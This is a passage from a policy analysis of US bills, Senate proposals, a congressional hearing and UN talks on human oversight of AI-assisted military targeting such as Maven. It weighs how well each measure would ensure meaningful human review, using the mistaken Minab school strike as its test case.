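- provide for "human oversight, approval, or a human-in-the-loop" whenever forces use one of these systems "for an intentionally lethal purpose";
- ensure, for five years, that a commander or operator verifies each target using "a secondary source or data that is not exclusively generated by artificial intelligence".

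H.R. 9729, a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would exempt missile defences and other systems that intercept incoming weapons. The House lists it as introduced on 16 July and referred to the Armed Services Committee.

The law defines autonomous weapons but not "artificial intelligence-enabled system". Maven seems to fit that term, so the law could cover decision-support systems, which Directive 3000.09 probably does not. The Pentagon could argue that Maven only advises, and that nobody uses it "for an intentionally lethal purpose".

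The duties to name someone and to keep a human involved require only that a person be present. Because of the word "or", oversight alone would be enough, and so would an approval that took one second.

Verification comes closer to testing quality, but the clause's wording leaves a serious gap. The false label at Minab came from a database that relied heavily on manual entry, so the database was not exclusively generated by AI. An officer could have complied with the law by checking Maven's recommendation against that database, and still approved the strike on the school. The clause would work better if it required a recent source independent of the one behind the recommendation.

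The Pentagon would also have to report within a year on how much the law had prevented or delayed the use of force. It would not have to report how many of the prevented strikes would have been mistakes, so Congress might learn more about the law's drawbacks than its benefits.

In *Human Judgment at Machine Speed* (Small Wars Journal, 2026), Eric Wesley, a retired general, and Aaron Poynton, who runs a defence technology company, argue that a stricter reading of the bill, one that rigidly demands approval in real time, could increase both civilian and American deaths. They describe an operator who has been awake for 18 hours and has seconds to confirm what the machine has already decided, and warn that the click may "become a ritual". They would rather have commanders set in advance the area, duration, class of target and conditions for aborting, with the strictest human review for systems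 that operate in populated areas or select people.

They also report a comparison by another retired general, John Murray. A young soldier who correctly identified vehicles on 80 per cent of flash cards could qualify as a tank gunner, while experimental algorithms reached about 98.8 per cent on recognition tasks. These figures suggest that the machine is better at telling tanks apart, but they are little evidence of whether it can recognize that a building has changed its use, which the picture may not show.

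### The defence bill and the Senate proposals

Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* called the must-pass annual defence bill the most likely place for limits on military AI. The Senate's draft would require commanders to exercise "ultimate human responsibility" over lethal force, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026). The draft would also in effect forbid nuclear launches by AI, and any lethal use of AI "without incorporation of appropriate levels of human judgment". That wording follows Directive 3000.09, and unless Congress defines it, the Pentagon will still decide what is appropriate.

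Barrett's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would add similar wording to the House bill. It covers only offensive lethal force by autonomous weapons, and the Secretary of Defense could waive it.

A provision from the House Armed Services Committee matters more for decision support. Foreign Policy In Focus reported in July that the provision would extend the Pentagon's AI policy to software that helps staff plan operations, develop targets, choose weapons or recommend attacks, or that significantly affects this work. Maven fits that description. Whether reviews improved would depend on what the extended policy required of reviewers.

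None of this was law by early December. Congress was still weighing chip export controls for the defence bill on 3 December, according to The Washington Sun's *Lawmakers Look for Trump's Approval to Move on Stricter AI Chip Export Controls* (2026).

Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) compares several bills that senators introduced in May and June. The table lists the provisions that most directly concern review.

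| Bill | Senators | Relevant provision |
|---|---|---|
| Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act | Coons, Reed | Sort AI systems by how much human judgement they need to limit risks to life |
| HALO Act | Schiff | Operators assess whether outputs comply with the law; tests include a realistic civilian presence |
| AI Guardrails Act | Slotkin | Show that the system's error rate is no higher than a trained operator's |
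| Secure and Accountable Military AI Act | Gillibrand | Send uncertain or anomalous outputs for extra human review |
| Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act | Kelly | Use training and design to help commanders understand the context |
| Warfighter AI Readiness and Preparedness Act | Kelly, Cotton | Study when AI improves or weakens human performance |

According to Just Security, most of the bills protect a human's authority to review or intervene but do not define how much time, information and independence a reviewer needs to make an informed judgement. Schiff's bill does more than most because it requires an officer to assess whether a strike is lawful, which the officer cannot do without information about the strike.

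Slotkin's error-rate test would have blocked early Maven software, which correctly identified tanks 60 per cent of the time, and only 30 per cent in snow, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts. But the test measures only the software's accuracy, and even accurate software can leave reviewers with more mistakes to find if it proposes many more targets. The study of human performance would not restrict anyone at first, but it could provide the evidence needed to set sensible limits on workload and review time.

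Gillibrand's rule would help when the software's output is uncertain. It would not have helped in the case of the Minab school unless the software had detected something odd in a record that appeared consistent.

### The hearing of 16 September

Witnesses told Congress on 16 September that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions, according to Oliverio (2026), *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*. The hearing appears to have been *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*, held by the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a bipartisan House body that holds hearings on human rights but does not write legislation.

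The listed witnesses were Amanda Klasing of Amnesty International USA, Anna Mysyshyn of the Institute for Innovative Governance, Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, Deborah Brown of Human Rights Watch and Joe Chapa, an applied ethics researcher at the University of Massachusetts Boston. They warned about the quality of approval, which most of the bills leave undefined. Feldstein later told O'Connor that militaries deploy these systems mainly to generate "as many potential high-value military targets for strikes as possible". If he is right, a rule that protects the reviewer's final say will not help much unless it also limits the number of proposals.

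### A moratorium and the talks at the United Nations

Human Rights Watch and the Stop Killer Robots campaign want states to stop using any AI system "as the basis for targeting decisions" until they meet several conditions. The data must be reliable and gathered without violating human rights. Users must be able to keep up with the system's speed and scale. Decisions to use force must be "deliberative and informed", and the systems must be predictable, explainable and traceable. These conditions test the quality of review more directly than the American bills do, although they leave states to decide how to measure it.

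A moratorium would also slow targeting the most. A force that now relies on a cell of 20 people would need many more analysts or have to strike far fewer targets. Interpreted strictly, a moratorium could even forbid software that finds a playground in a new image, since dropping a target is also a targeting decision. The campaign could avoid this by exempting tools that only provide reasons to hold fire.

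A moratorium would be difficult to enforce because a commander could always say that a strike was based on human judgement and that the AI only contributed to it. It also would not have corrected the Minab record, which predated the AI tools that recommended the target, though a slower first day might have given someone time to look at the building again.

Human Rights Watch made its case as part of informal exchanges on military AI in Geneva in June 2026. The UN General Assembly had called for the exchanges in resolution 80/58. They can influence later negotiations but do not bind anyone. States discuss autonomous weapons separately, mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, where an expert group had a mandate to prepare elements of a possible agreement for the convention's 2026 review conference. In June, Human Rights Watch was still calling for a binding treaty on those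 weapons, but a treaty limited to them would not affect an officer who approves targets in Maven.

Human Rights Watch also asked states to develop common good practices for testing, auditing and reviewing military AI after its use. States could start on this without agreeing on what meaningful human control means. For example, they could agree on a set of false target files and publish how often their reviewers rejected them, without revealing any real targets.
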